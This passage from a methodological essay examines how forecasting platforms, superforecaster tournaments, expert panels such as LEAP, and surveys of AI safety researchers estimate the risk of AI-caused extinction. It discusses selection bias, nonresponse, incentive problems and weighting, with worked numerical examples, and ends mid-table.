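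Most of the remaining gap concerned what would happen after AI became powerful. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median was 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would remain to kill every human, and how well society would respond to the danger.

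These disagreements came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future. Many sceptics still found their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that they would consider a 1% risk high.

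Evidence that would resolve before 2030 can do little to change assumptions like these, but other people's opinions apparently can. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think there is most likely a sensible reason for this, which is that when people whose judgement you trust change their minds, it suggests they have learned something new. But it also means that members of the same community don't form their estimates independently, so recruiting ten more people through the same network adds much less information than recruiting ten strangers.

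## Checking forecasting platforms, forecasting teams and AI safety researchers

The XPT's organisers knew who had applied, but public forecasting sites have no sampling frame, so nobody can calculate a response rate or say whose views the answers should represent. Anyone can open an account and choose which questions to answer, so someone who thinks AI risk is silly can forecast elections for years without answering a question about extinction.

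### How Metaculus and Manifold arrive at a number

Metaculus publishes the median of its users' probabilities, giving more weight to recent forecasts. In its example, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. If the user who forecast 60% withdraws, the prediction falls to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind.

The site keeps each user's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 468 standing forecasts, the newest 28 or so carry half the total weight, and the effective sample size is only about 80.

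Metaculus users forecast whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of humanity. Around October 2024, Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* showed a community prediction of 68% from 226 forecasters. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) showed 45% once there were 241 forecasters. The newest 15 of 241 forecasts carry about 41% of the weight, so a few newcomers could have caused most of that drop even if none of the earlier users changed their forecasts.

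Manifold is a prediction market that runs mainly on play money called mana. A YES share pays one mana if the event happens, and a NO share pays one if it does not. A trader who thinks the event has a 20% chance can expect to profit by buying YES shares at 0.14 mana, and buying them pushes the price up. Manifold treats the resulting price as a probability. Traders who stake more have more influence, whereas each Metaculus user has one forecast however confident they are. A commenter quoted in *Metaculus and medians* complains that the Metaculus approach lets someone who is bluffing count as much as an expert.

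Metaculus probably attracts more people who worry about AI than a random website. It lists AI and effective altruism among its main subjects, and one of its founders, Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of technologies such as AI. Yet some of its best-known extinction forecasts are low.

### The figures and who gave them

| Platform | Event | Date of figure | Forecasters or traders | Estimate |
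|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Human extinction before 2100, any cause | November 2025 | about 1,700 | 1% |
| Metaculus | AI reduces the population below 5,000 before 2100 | October 2025 | 76 | 2% |
| Metaculus | Population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100, any cause | November 2025 | 413 | 35% |
| Metaculus | AI is the cause, if such a catastrophe occurs | June 2026 | 468 | 25% |
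| Manifold | AI wipes out humanity before 2060 | June 2026 | 209 | 12% |
| Manifold | AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | June 2026 | 814 | 14% |

The 1% comes from jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), and the 2% from lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024). Oddly, the figure for AI alone is higher than the figure for all causes together. Both could be right if AI catastrophes often left a few thousand survivors, but a likelier explanation is that different people answered the two questions, and the 76 who answered the second had chosen a question with AI in its title.

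Metaculus has no widely answered question on AI catastrophe itself, but the probability can be estimated from two other forecasts. Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) gives a 35% chance of a catastrophe, and Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* gives a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened. Multiplying them gives about 9%. LEAP's experts gave 5% under a very similar definition. The Metaculus figure is higher because its users expect more catastrophes of every kind. LEAP's experts gave only 10% to a catastrophe from any cause, compared with 35% on Metaculus.

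Multiplying the answers of two different crowds is risky and can give results that conflict with direct forecasts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* used Metaculus community predictions to calculate a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95% by 2100. At the time, the community prediction on the direct extinction question was 0.3%. In a separate question, 44 users gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow a fall of roughly that size. Multiplying 12.16% by 22% gives an extinction risk of about 2.7%, nine times the direct prediction. Metaculus also used to publish an aggregate that gave more weight to users with good records, which put the chance of the 95% fall at only 3.66%.

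Averages can also hide disagreement among forecasters. On the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, 70 forecasters had a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. Those figures would result if about one forecaster in eight were nearly certain of extinction and the rest all said 1%. With a split like that, a few new forecasters from either group could change the mean a lot.

The Manifold prices in the table come from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, which republishes them. They are six or seven times the Metaculus figure for AI, and forecasters on the two platforms also face different incentives.

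### Nobody can collect on extinction

A Manifold trader who correctly predicts human extinction cannot collect the winnings. At a price of 14%, a NO share costs 0.86 mana and pays 1 if humanity reaches 2100. A trader who buys NO and survives gains 16%, whether they thought the risk was 1% or 50%, but this is a poor return of about 0.2% a year.

People who trade for profit therefore have little reason to be there. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* says that such markets trade more like opinion polls, and a commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls them polls weighted by mana. The remaining traders may want to express a view or move a number that others will quote, and some may just enjoy trading.

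The prices look as if few people were correcting them. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found that markets on AI wiping out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all priced between 12% and 13%. Taken literally, this means almost no risk in the 90 years after 2060. A commenter on Manifold also noticed that a market on extinction from any cause was priced below one on extinction from AI, which cannot be right if both have the same deadline.

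Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction is very likely, tried to avoid the problem with a market that closes early. It concerns extinction by 2030 but will be cancelled in 2027, when everyone gets back the mana they still have in it. Traders keep any profit they made from price changes, for example by buying YES at 13% and selling at 20%. When *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compared this market with an ordinary one on the same event, Yudkowsky's stood at 13% and the ordinary one at 5%.

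The gap could exist because the ordinary market's incentives push its price down, or may also reflect that Yudkowsky's followers were more likely to find his market. Closing early also has a drawback, because traders now earn mana by guessing what other traders will think in 2027.

Another market, DismalScientist's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), depends on a survey rather than on extinction itself. It resolves YES if the median probability of an extremely bad outcome in the 2024 ESPAI exceeds 5%. In 2026, with the results still unpublished, 49 traders, some of them bots, had put the chance of that at 69%. Traders can win by betting on either answer, but they are forecasting researchers' opinions.

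The same problem arises on Metaculus, which awards points. Its *Scores FAQ* describes proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. This fails for extinction questions because forecasters can receive a score only if humanity survives. Under a Brier score, for example, someone who believes the risk is 20% would receive a penalty after survival of 0.04 for forecasting 20% and none for forecasting 0%.

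One user half-jokingly recommended the lowest possible forecast for this reason. A reply in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* put the chance that the user would ever benefit at about one in 10,000, by multiplying the chances that Metaculus would exist in 2100 (6%), that the user would be alive (1%), and that the user would still care about the points (15%). So the incentive to lie on a question about 2100 is tiny, though it could matter for a question about 2030.

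Forecasters have just as little incentive to think hard about 2100. Eli Lifland, a co-founder of Samotsvety, complains in the post accompanying the team's AI forecasts (Samotsvety, 2022) that Metaculus rewards very shallow forecasts on many questions. Lifland guesses that under 20% of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done as much work as reading Joe Carlsmith's long report on whether AI systems might seek power and disempower humanity.

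### Samotsvety and the superforecasters

Samotsvety's members had mostly read or at least skimmed that report. The founders had forecast together on a site now called INFER and invited others with very good records, mainly from Good Judgment Open. In September 2022, 11 members gave a combined 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe prevented it.

Lifland combined the members' forecasts by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. For example, forecasts of 10% and 50% are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean of those odds is 1 to 3, or 25%, while the ordinary average of the forecasts is 30%. The members' forecasts of takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so even the lowest was above the XPT superforecasters' median forecast of AI catastrophe (2.13%).

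Differences between the questions can't fully explain the gap between the two groups' forecasts, because both groups also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) under almost the same definition, roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour. Samotsvety gave it a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years. Hadshar reports that the XPT's superforecasters gave it a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, which was 48 years away.

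Different expectations about timing don't explain the disagreement about danger either. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, Samotsvety put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38%, while the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%. An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, but that difference is unlikely to explain a 38-fold gap.

Carlsmith later had superforecasters assess the premises of the power-seeking report, which brings the wording closer to Samotsvety's question. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reports still disagreeing with the superforecasters after hearing them out, as some XPT experts did, so the closer wording evidently did not produce agreement.

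Time spent is a weak explanation for the difference between these forecasts. Samotsvety discussed the report section by section in a few weekly meetings, while the sceptics in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, most of them superforecasters, worked for a median of 80 hours and still ended at 0.12%.

Technical knowledge doesn't explain Samotsvety's forecasts much better. About five members had some expertise in AI. Lifland's came from some undergraduate research and a job applying AI to reasoning at Ought, a non-profit research lab. The XPT's AI experts generally knew more, and their median probability of AI catastrophe was 12%.

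Social ties explain more. Lifland combined the forecasts of the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined, and got 14%. This implies about 38% for the other six, if we ignore the fact that extreme forecasts were dropped. The five were slightly more confident than the whole team that transformative AI would arrive by 2100 (86% against 81%), so the ties seem to be associated with beliefs about how dangerous AI is but not about how soon it will arrive.

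Fourteen per cent is still more than six times the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe. But the group had some influence on the five. They had been in the same discussions, and several had become more involved in effective altruism since joining. The founders had also chosen members partly for making sensible comments, and people tend to find a comment more sensible when they agree with it.

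However, Lifland had expected the team to be very sceptical of Carlsmith's report and was surprised when almost everyone gave disempowerment by 2070 a probability of at least 5%. The founders therefore don't seem to have picked members for their views on AI. That leaves a real disagreement between two groups with good records, probably partly because they treat arguments about unprecedented events differently.

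### Two surveys of AI safety researchers

If people with ties to a community tend to give high estimates, people who work full time on AI safety should give even higher ones. Two surveys in 2021 found that they did, though the averages differed. The 44 respondents to Bensinger's survey gave a mean estimate of 40% and a median of 30%. The 75 respondents to a survey by Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett gave a mean of 23% and a median of 10%.

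Their question included harm from deliberate misuse of AI, and Bensinger's did not, so consistent respondents should have given them higher figures than they gave Bensinger. One possible reason they did not is that Bensinger's survey had a larger share of respondents from his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 1 of 43 in the other.

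| Respondents to Bensinger's survey | Number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Other named employers, including OpenAI | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| No employer named | 17 | 45% | 35% |
| All | 44 | 40% | 30% |

Removing the five MIRI respondents would lower the mean only to 35%, which closes less than a third of the gap. Some of the 17 who named no employer may also have worked at MIRI. If five or six of them did and gave similar answers, the mean for everyone else would be about 28%, much nearer to 23%. But the median was 26% among the 22 at other named employers and 10% in the other survey, so MIRI respondents can't be the only reason for the difference.

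Bensinger invited staff at DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other team included several smaller institutes and looked for people who had formed their own view of the risk. Bensinger's respondents filled in a blank, while the other team's chose from a list that began at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%. Respondents could easily infer from this list that small numbers were normal.

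Safety researchers disagree widely about AI risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that individual estimates in the survey by Carlier and colleagues ranged from 0.1% to 100%. It also notes that the respondents' concern is unsurprising, since they had already devoted their careers to the problem.

A newer sample has the same limitation. In February 2026, 59 people attending an invitation-only meeting on existential security gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, then circulated essays by prominent members of that group before asking for their opinions. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays.

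### Whether the concern or the job came first

Safety researchers might be worried because worried people are more likely to take safety jobs. Or the work might make them worried, either because they learn things outsiders don't know or because they work with worried colleagues. A high estimate is better evidence of danger if it comes from something the researcher learned on the job than if they already held it when they started.

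Researchers working on much the same subject gave a median estimate of 70% at MIRI and 26% elsewhere. This is what one would expect if people choose workplaces that suit their views, but colleagues could also have persuaded one another after they arrived. The range of estimates within the field is more informative. If the work reliably led people to the same conclusion, few experienced researchers would put the risk at 1% or below. Someone who puts it at 5% could well join the field too, since a 5% risk of extinction would justify a career.

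A field's average risk estimate can rise because people leave, even if no one learns anything new. Suppose 100 people start in AI safety, all putting the risk at 10%. After three years, half have moved to 15% and half to 5%, so the average is unchanged. If half of those at 5% then lose interest and leave, the average among the 75 who remain is almost 12%.

A good study would therefore ask people for their estimates before they enter the field and keep asking, including after they leave. A training programme with more qualified applicants than places could also choose among them by lottery. Comparing applicants' initial estimates with those of other students would measure selection, and comparing the later estimates of lottery winners and losers would measure the effect of the training. Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI safety, or a survey of people who have left the field.

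The closest evidence comes from the adversarial collaboration, in which the sceptics hardly changed their views after eight weeks of considering the arguments. This supports the selection explanation, since exposure to the case for concern did not make them much more concerned. But the organisers had chosen them for their scepticism, and 80 hours is much less exposure than a career would give.

Plenty of people have changed their minds after getting involved, in both directions. One XPT participant put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% during the tournament and later said the figure would now be significantly higher, probably in the 30s. Some of the collaboration's concerned participants lowered their estimates. However, people who write about changing their minds are a selected group too.

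### Reasons to answer high or low

Even in a well-chosen sample, people may not report their true estimates. Bensinger suggested that researchers understate their fears in public because a low but worrying number sounds more scientific than a high one, which sounds like prophecy. Some may also fear starting a panic, encouraging a race to build AI first or prompting bad regulation.

One researcher, discussing Bensinger's results, described giving unusually low probabilities of early transformative AI when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. In an earlier survey that was probably anonymous, the researcher had still felt uneasy about answering 65% because respected colleagues seemed likely to say 10%.

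If this were common, anonymous surveys should give higher figures than estimates people publish under their own names. Bensinger's results fit that prediction, since they would rank around fourth from the top among about 15 earlier estimates that someone had collected. But three earlier anonymous surveys gave notably lower figures than Bensinger's, which is evidence against it. The questions and populations varied too much for either comparison to be conclusive.

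Social pressure and self-interest can also raise estimates, though nobody has measured either effect. Bensinger thought some respondents might have wanted to agree with a survey author known to consider the risk high. People who work on AI risk also have a reason to believe it is large, because that makes their work more important, and at least one commenter on the survey admitted that this applied to them.

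Employees of AI companies might give lower estimates because they have money and pride invested in the product. Respondents from OpenAI had a mean of 21%, below the 28% for all named employers other than MIRI, but the medians were the same at 26%. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers in industry and academia also had the same median. These figures show little sign of an effect, but they predate most of the growth in AI companies' value, and OpenAI's safety researchers may have gone there because they thought the risk was manageable.

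Dislike of the subject is the hardest motive to study because people who feel it mostly leave no record of it. A couple of people who refused the ESPAI said they did not want to help the research have its expected effects. On Metaculus and Manifold, a person who finds the topic ridiculous scrolls past, and the sites don't publish how many users saw a question but didn't forecast. Metaculus could test this with little effort by asking a random sample of its active users to forecast extinction from AI, then comparing their answers with those of users who chose the question themselves.

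## Recruiting a panel that depends less on who volunteers

Participants in Metaculus, Manifold and the XPT largely volunteered. An organiser can instead list the people whose views matter and try to recruit them, including those who would never have volunteered. LEAP is the best-documented attempt to do this with AI experts, but only about 7% of the people on its lists took part.

### Defining the population and listing its members

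Organisers should define whose views they want before looking up any names, because otherwise the definition tends to drift towards whoever is easy to reach. They also need to check that people meet the definition before paying them. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) had 147 experts complete a survey that took about eight hours, then excluded 26 who didn't meet the criteria. At $100 an hour, paying those 26 would have cost roughly $20,000.

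For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues divided the experts policymakers would consult into four groups and built each list from public records:

- **Computer scientists:** the most-cited AI authors, with places reserved for people early or midway in their careers, and the lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two conferences.
- **Economists:** highly cited authors on AI, technology and growth, and members of an existing panel of prominent economists.
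- **Industry:** people credited on leading AI models, and engineers at heavily funded AI companies.
- **Policy:** up to five research staff from each of 62 think tanks or programmes within them.

Recruiting from a list like this avoids a weakness of the XPT, which depended on people seeing an advertisement. But the list is only as complete as the records used to build it. To survey American households, the research organisation NORC selects 1,514 small areas and lists the homes in them from postal records. AI companies publish no comparable records. LEAP's organisers wanted 550 engineers from the 30 best-funded companies but found 370, and their database had no contact details for ten of the companies.

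### Random invitations and a growing list

If a list is too long to pursue properly, the organiser should draw names from it at random. Random selection stops organisers from favouring people they know, and the shorter list lets them spend more on each person. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which larger invitation lists tended to have lower response rates. The median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for a list of over 20,000 was around 10%. Sending a personal letter and several reminders to 2,000 people chosen at random may therefore produce a panel that represents the field better than sending a single email to all 20,000.

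LEAP sampled people at random from its industry and policy sources, but in the other two groups it mostly invited everyone who met the criteria. When too few people replied, the organisers enlarged all four lists.

| Group | Initial list | Full list | Took part | Share of full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
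| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The table counts 280 participants, but Murphy and colleagues report 339 experts for the whole panel, perhaps because the table leaves out people who joined on another expert's recommendation. If we count all 339 and add the 172 people invited through recommendations to the total invited, the participation rate is about 8%.

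At think tanks where 10% or fewer had responded, the organisers invited up to 20 more staff. This made the panel bigger but did nothing about the people who had already declined. If only the staff most worried about AI reply, the extra invitations will mostly add more worried people. Spending the same effort on the original invitees would have given a smaller panel that was easier to interpret.

Referrals have a similar problem, because the people making them have already agreed to take part. LEAP's organisers reduced it by asking each expert to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. But sceptics who know a worried colleague may not be typical of sceptics. Organisers who use referrals should also publish the results without the referred experts.

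The superforecasters were far easier to recruit than the experts. LEAP invited 67, and its panel has 60. In the economic survey by Karger and colleagues, 38 of 54 superforecasters completed the task, compared with 3% of the experts. These studies therefore compare most of the invited superforecasters with a small minority of the invited experts. The higher response rate doesn't make the superforecasters a fairer sample of careful thinkers, because they had all volunteered for forecasting long before.

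### Why so few people in industry took part

Policy researchers were three times as likely as industry staff to join LEAP. The gap matters because people at AI companies may know about systems that outsiders haven't seen.

Some of them probably never saw the invitation. Murphy and colleagues don't report how many messages bounced, and contact details from a business database go out of date quickly in an industry where people often change jobs. Confidentiality probably deterred others. Several LEAP members skip questions on which they have inside information, and people in the same position may have found it simpler to decline the invitation. The payment may also mean little to a well-paid engineer.

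None of these reasons has much to do with opinions about risk, and the low response from industry made little difference in the ESPAI. But a low response rate can still hide a bias within the companies if safety researchers answer and the people training the models do not.

The final panel has 76 industry experts because the organisers reclassified people by their current employer. Only 20 of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so we can't learn much from LEAP about opinion inside any one of these companies. An organiser could do better by getting a company's permission to draw names at random from its staff directory, and promising staff that managers would not see individual answers. But the companies that agreed might differ from those that refused.

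### Invitations, payment and reminders

The invitation should give people with strong views on AI risk no special reason to accept or refuse, which is why the ESPAI's is vague. LEAP had a further advantage because its first three surveys covered general progress, science and social effects, and the Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask the panel about catastrophe until about a year after it began. Few people can have joined in mid-2025 to influence answers to questions so far off, although anyone who remembered the XPT might have guessed they were coming.

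A vague invitation damages trust. One ESPAI respondent, for example, later regretted taking part. Organisers can limit the damage by naming the subject before the questions begin and paying people even if they skip them.

Nobody seems to have tested how much the invitation's wording matters with AI researchers. AI Impacts' informal trial of logos and affiliations compared only response rates, not opinions. A proper test would send the vague wording to a random half of the list and an invitation that mentions extinction to the other half, then compare the forecasts. It would have to be large, because with 2,000 people in each half and a 15% response rate, a difference of less than about eight percentage points in the share of concerned respondents could easily be chance.

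Payment gives people a reason to answer even if they don't care about the subject. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for completing 12 surveys over a year, or about $167 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, so the rate is about $227 an hour. If all 339 experts answered everything, LEAP would pay them $678,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. AI Impacts pays $50 for its much shorter questionnaire and complains that it is hard to send money to 2,000 people in many countries.

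LEAP pays more but also asks far more of its participants, so its lower participation rate doesn't show that higher pay is ineffective. Only random assignment can separate the effect of pay from the effect of workload. AI Impacts has tried different amounts over the years but has not published the results. It has suggested paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring the effect.

The results for reminders are better. AI Impacts' response rate usually rises from the 8–9% of that 2022 trial to about 17% after several reminders, though some of the late respondents would have answered without them, so reminders don't account for the whole increase. They cost almost nothing, but they mainly bring in people who were busy or forgetful and do little to recruit a researcher who has read the invitation and thinks the exercise is nonsense.

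### Keeping records on people who do not answer

An organiser who invites people from a list can look up everyone on it, including those who never reply. LEAP's invitees and respondents were similar in experience and citations, but staff of the leading AI companies were 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents, so they were about 0.4 times as likely to take part as other invitees. People with ties to effective altruism were 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents, so they were about 2.4 times as likely as others.

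The second ratio implies a much smaller gap in participation between people with different opinions. If 80% of people with such ties and 35% of everyone else are concerned about AI, concerned people would be only about 1.3 times as likely as unconcerned people to take part. The 2.4 may also overstate the difference in willingness, because some respondents came through referrals, and people tend to recommend others from their own circle.

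Looking people up takes a lot of work, and most public facts about them are only loosely related to their opinions. But many researchers have signed open letters about AI risk or dismissed the idea in interviews, and an organiser could record this for a random few hundred people on the list before sending any invitations. If signatories then responded at twice the rate of everyone else, that would be much better evidence that opinions affect who takes part than a difference in response rates between men and women.

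Publishing how a panel was recruited lets others check the result. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) asks pollsters to state whether everyone on the list had a known chance of selection, how they recruited people, and whether they used AI-generated responses. It also asks them to say when any of this information is missing. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that LEAP is mostly not a random sample by that standard.

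### Keeping the people who join

A panel can lose the benefit of careful recruitment if the people who leave differ from those who stay. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third. The 23% figure seems inconsistent with LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which counts 277 expert respondents. A 23% fall to 277 would require about 360 experts in the first wave, but only 339 completed at least one of the first three waves. If the count of 277 is right, the fall was at most 18%.

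By February 2026 the number had fallen to 231. The institute's summary does not include how many answered the catastrophe questions that May and June. If losses continued at 4% a wave for three years, only about a quarter of the third wave's experts would remain.

Opinion surveys have the same problem on a larger scale. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 86% of the panel members Pew approached in June answered the survey, but that the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or had since left it. Readers should look for the second rate in any survey that uses a panel.

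NIMLAS (2026), a review of research on attrition, distinguishes participants whom researchers can't locate from those who can be reached but don't respond, perhaps because of fatigue, fading interest or lack of time. Collecting private email addresses at enrolment would make it easier to keep in touch with AI researchers who change employers. Fading interest is more worrying than lost contact, because people who expect little to come of AI are probably the first to tire of monthly questions about it.

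One advantage of a panel over a single survey is that the organiser already has forecasts from the people who leave. LEAP could compare the 2025 forecasts of members who answered the catastrophe questions with those of members who had left by then. It could also recruit a new random group each year and check whether their answers differ from those of existing members.

### Three ways to detect a lean

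All these steps reduce the influence of volunteers without showing how much remains. Three designs can measure it, at rising cost.

The easiest method is to **compare early and late responders**. Someone who answered only after the fourth reminder almost didn't answer, and may resemble the people who never did. If 44% of those who answered the first email were concerned about AI but only 36% of late responders were, the figure for nonrespondents would probably be below 36%. ESPAI rounds would suit this comparison because roughly half of the respondents answer only after reminders. But late responders may just be busy, while many nonrespondents may object to the subject, so finding no difference between early and late answers is only weak evidence that nonrespondents hold similar views.

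**Following up a random sample of nonrespondents** is more convincing. The organiser picks some of them by lottery and does whatever it takes to get an answer, such as telephoning, offering ten times the money and cutting the questionnaire to one question. Here is an example with invented numbers. An organiser invites 2,000 researchers, and 300 respond, of whom 40% are concerned. From the 1,700 who did not, the organiser draws 200 at random and offers each $500. Of these, 120 answer, and 30 of them, or 25%, are concerned. The estimate for the whole list is

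0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 25% = 6% + 21.25% = about 27%

The first round alone would have given 40%. Pooling all 420 answers equally would give 36%, which is also wrong, because each of the 120 late answers represents about 14 nonrespondents. To estimate a median forecast, the organiser would give each late answer about 14 times the weight of a first-round answer and take the weighted median.

The margin of sampling error is about seven points either way, almost all of it from the small follow-up. The 80 people who still refused add further uncertainty. If none of them were concerned, the share for the whole list would be about 19%, and if all of them were, it would be 53%. That range is wide, but without the follow-up it would run from 6% to 91%. The 120 extra answers would cost $60,000, four times the total for the first 300, at $50 each.

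The third design is to **randomise the strength of recruitment**. The organiser splits the list at random, offers one half more money or sends it more reminders, and compares the two halves' answers. Apart from chance, the halves held the same opinions before recruitment, so any further difference in their answers must come from who responded, provided the money didn't change what people said.

In another invented case, the organiser offers $50 to one half and $500 to the other, with 1,000 people in each half. For $50, 100 respond and 45 of them are concerned. For $500, 250 respond and 90 are concerned. If everyone who would answer for $50 would also answer for $500, the larger payment brought in 150 extra people, 45 of whom are concerned. That is 30%, compared with 45% among those who responded for $50. The organiser has detected that opinion itself affects who responds, without having to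 find a public characteristic that correlates with it.

The views of the 75% who would refuse even $500 are still unknown. If they resemble the 150 extra respondents, the share for the whole list is 31.5%. If concern keeps falling as people get harder to persuade, the share is lower, but estimating how much lower requires assuming a pattern for the decline. A straight line through the two groups would reach zero concern before half the list had answered, which is absurd.

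The design also needs many people. With 100 and 250 answers, the gap between 45% and 36% could easily be chance, and reliably detecting an effect that size would take three or four thousand people in each half. The ESPAI's list is long enough for that, but LEAP's entire list is not.

### A long task or a broad sample

The more an organiser asks of people, the fewer accept and the less typical they are likely to be. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts for an eight-hour survey that paid $100 an hour, a rate that presumably appeals less to eminent economists than to junior ones. The economists who completed it were younger and less eminent than those on the recruitment list. Only 26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of the list, and 10% had at least 10,000 citations, compared with 26%. Well-known economists such as Nobel laureates made up 11% of the list but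 only two of the 69 economists who completed the survey.

In return, the organisers got forecasts with written reasons, and they could ask people to correct answers that contradicted one another. The corrections made little difference to the overall results. That is some evidence that a shorter survey would have produced similar medians, but it doesn't show how eight hours of thought affected the forecasts.

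LEAP's panel answered an abridged version of the same survey in February 2026. Its economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a median chance of 20%, twice the median among economists who took the full survey. The two groups gave similar forecasts of economic growth if progress was rapid. The shorter survey may have attracted economists with different opinions about AI or led them to answer differently, but most of LEAP's answers also came after several more months of AI progress.

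An organiser with $100,000 for payments can get 2,000 short answers at $50 each or 125 long ones at $800 each. If 40% of respondents are concerned, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way for the short survey and nine for the long one. Small samples are therefore a poor way to measure what a field believes, though they may be a good way to learn the reasons for those beliefs.

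An organiser can send a short questionnaire to a broad random sample, then invite a random part of those who answer to do the long task. The questionnaire records everyone's forecast before the long task begins. Suppose the median forecast on the questionnaire is 5%, and the people who accept the long task finish it at a median of 2%. If they also started at 5%, the task changed their minds. If they started at 2%, the task attracted people who were already less worried.

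## Reweighting the answers that came in

However carefully an organiser recruits, some groups will reply more readily than others. Weighting corrects for this by counting answers from over-represented groups less and answers from under-represented groups more. It takes little effort, and pollsters do it routinely, but it works only on characteristics the organiser has measured.

### A worked example

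People with ties to effective altruism were 28% of LEAP's respondents but 14% of the people it invited. Those shares are real, and the opinions in this example are invented. Suppose people with ties give an AI catastrophe a 20% chance on average and everyone else gives it 5%. The raw mean is

0.28 × 20% + 0.72 × 5% = 9.2%

Each person's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the respondents. That is 0.14 ÷ 0.28 = 0.5 for people with ties and 0.86 ÷ 0.72 = about 1.19 for everyone else. The weighted mean is

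0.14 × 20% + 0.86 × 5% = 7.1%

Weighting costs some precision. The usual formula for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 100 respondents, this gives

100² ÷ (28 × 0.5² + 72 × 1.194²) = about 91

The loss is small because none of the weights is large. If people with ties were only 2% of the respondents, each would need a weight of 7, and the effective sample size would fall to about 58.

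The mean fell by almost a quarter, but the median may not have changed. Here is one set of answers that fits the two averages.

| Answer | People with ties | Everyone else | Respondents | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 30 | 30 | 35.8 |
| 5% | 4 | 22 | 26 | 28.3 |
| 10% | 12 | 18 | 30 | 27.5 |
| 20% | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |

Before weighting, 56 of the 100 respondents gave 5% or less, and 30 gave 1%, so the median is 5%. Weighting raises those figures to about 64 and 36 but leaves the median at 5%. It would also be 5% if the organiser threw out everyone with ties. The median can jump here too, because people answer in round numbers. If seven of the people without ties who answered 5% had answered 10% instead, the raw median would have been 10% and the weighted median 5%.

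### Cells and totals

The example uses **cell weighting**, also called poststratification, with only two cells. An organiser can use more characteristics by dividing the population into narrower cells, such as male economists in Europe with more than 20 years of experience. The organiser then needs to know how many people are in each cell and to have at least one respondent from each.

The second requirement quickly becomes impossible to meet. LEAP weights its experts on eight characteristics, each with two to four categories. Combining all of them would produce 6,144 cells for 339 experts, so nearly all the cells would be empty, and an empty cell has no answers to weight. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman, 2021) gives a polling example, also with eight characteristics, in which the cells with any respondents covered less than a quarter of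 the population.

**Raking** avoids the problem because it needs only the total for each characteristic, such as the share of people with ties and the share at leading AI companies. The organiser adjusts the weights to match each total in turn, then repeats the process because each adjustment slightly disturbs the previous match. Suppose the targets are LEAP's real figures, 14% with ties and 18% at leading AI companies, and that the 100 respondents divide as in the first column.

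| | Respondents | After matching ties | After matching labs | After repeating until both match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, leading lab | 4 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Ties, elsewhere | 24 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 9.2 |
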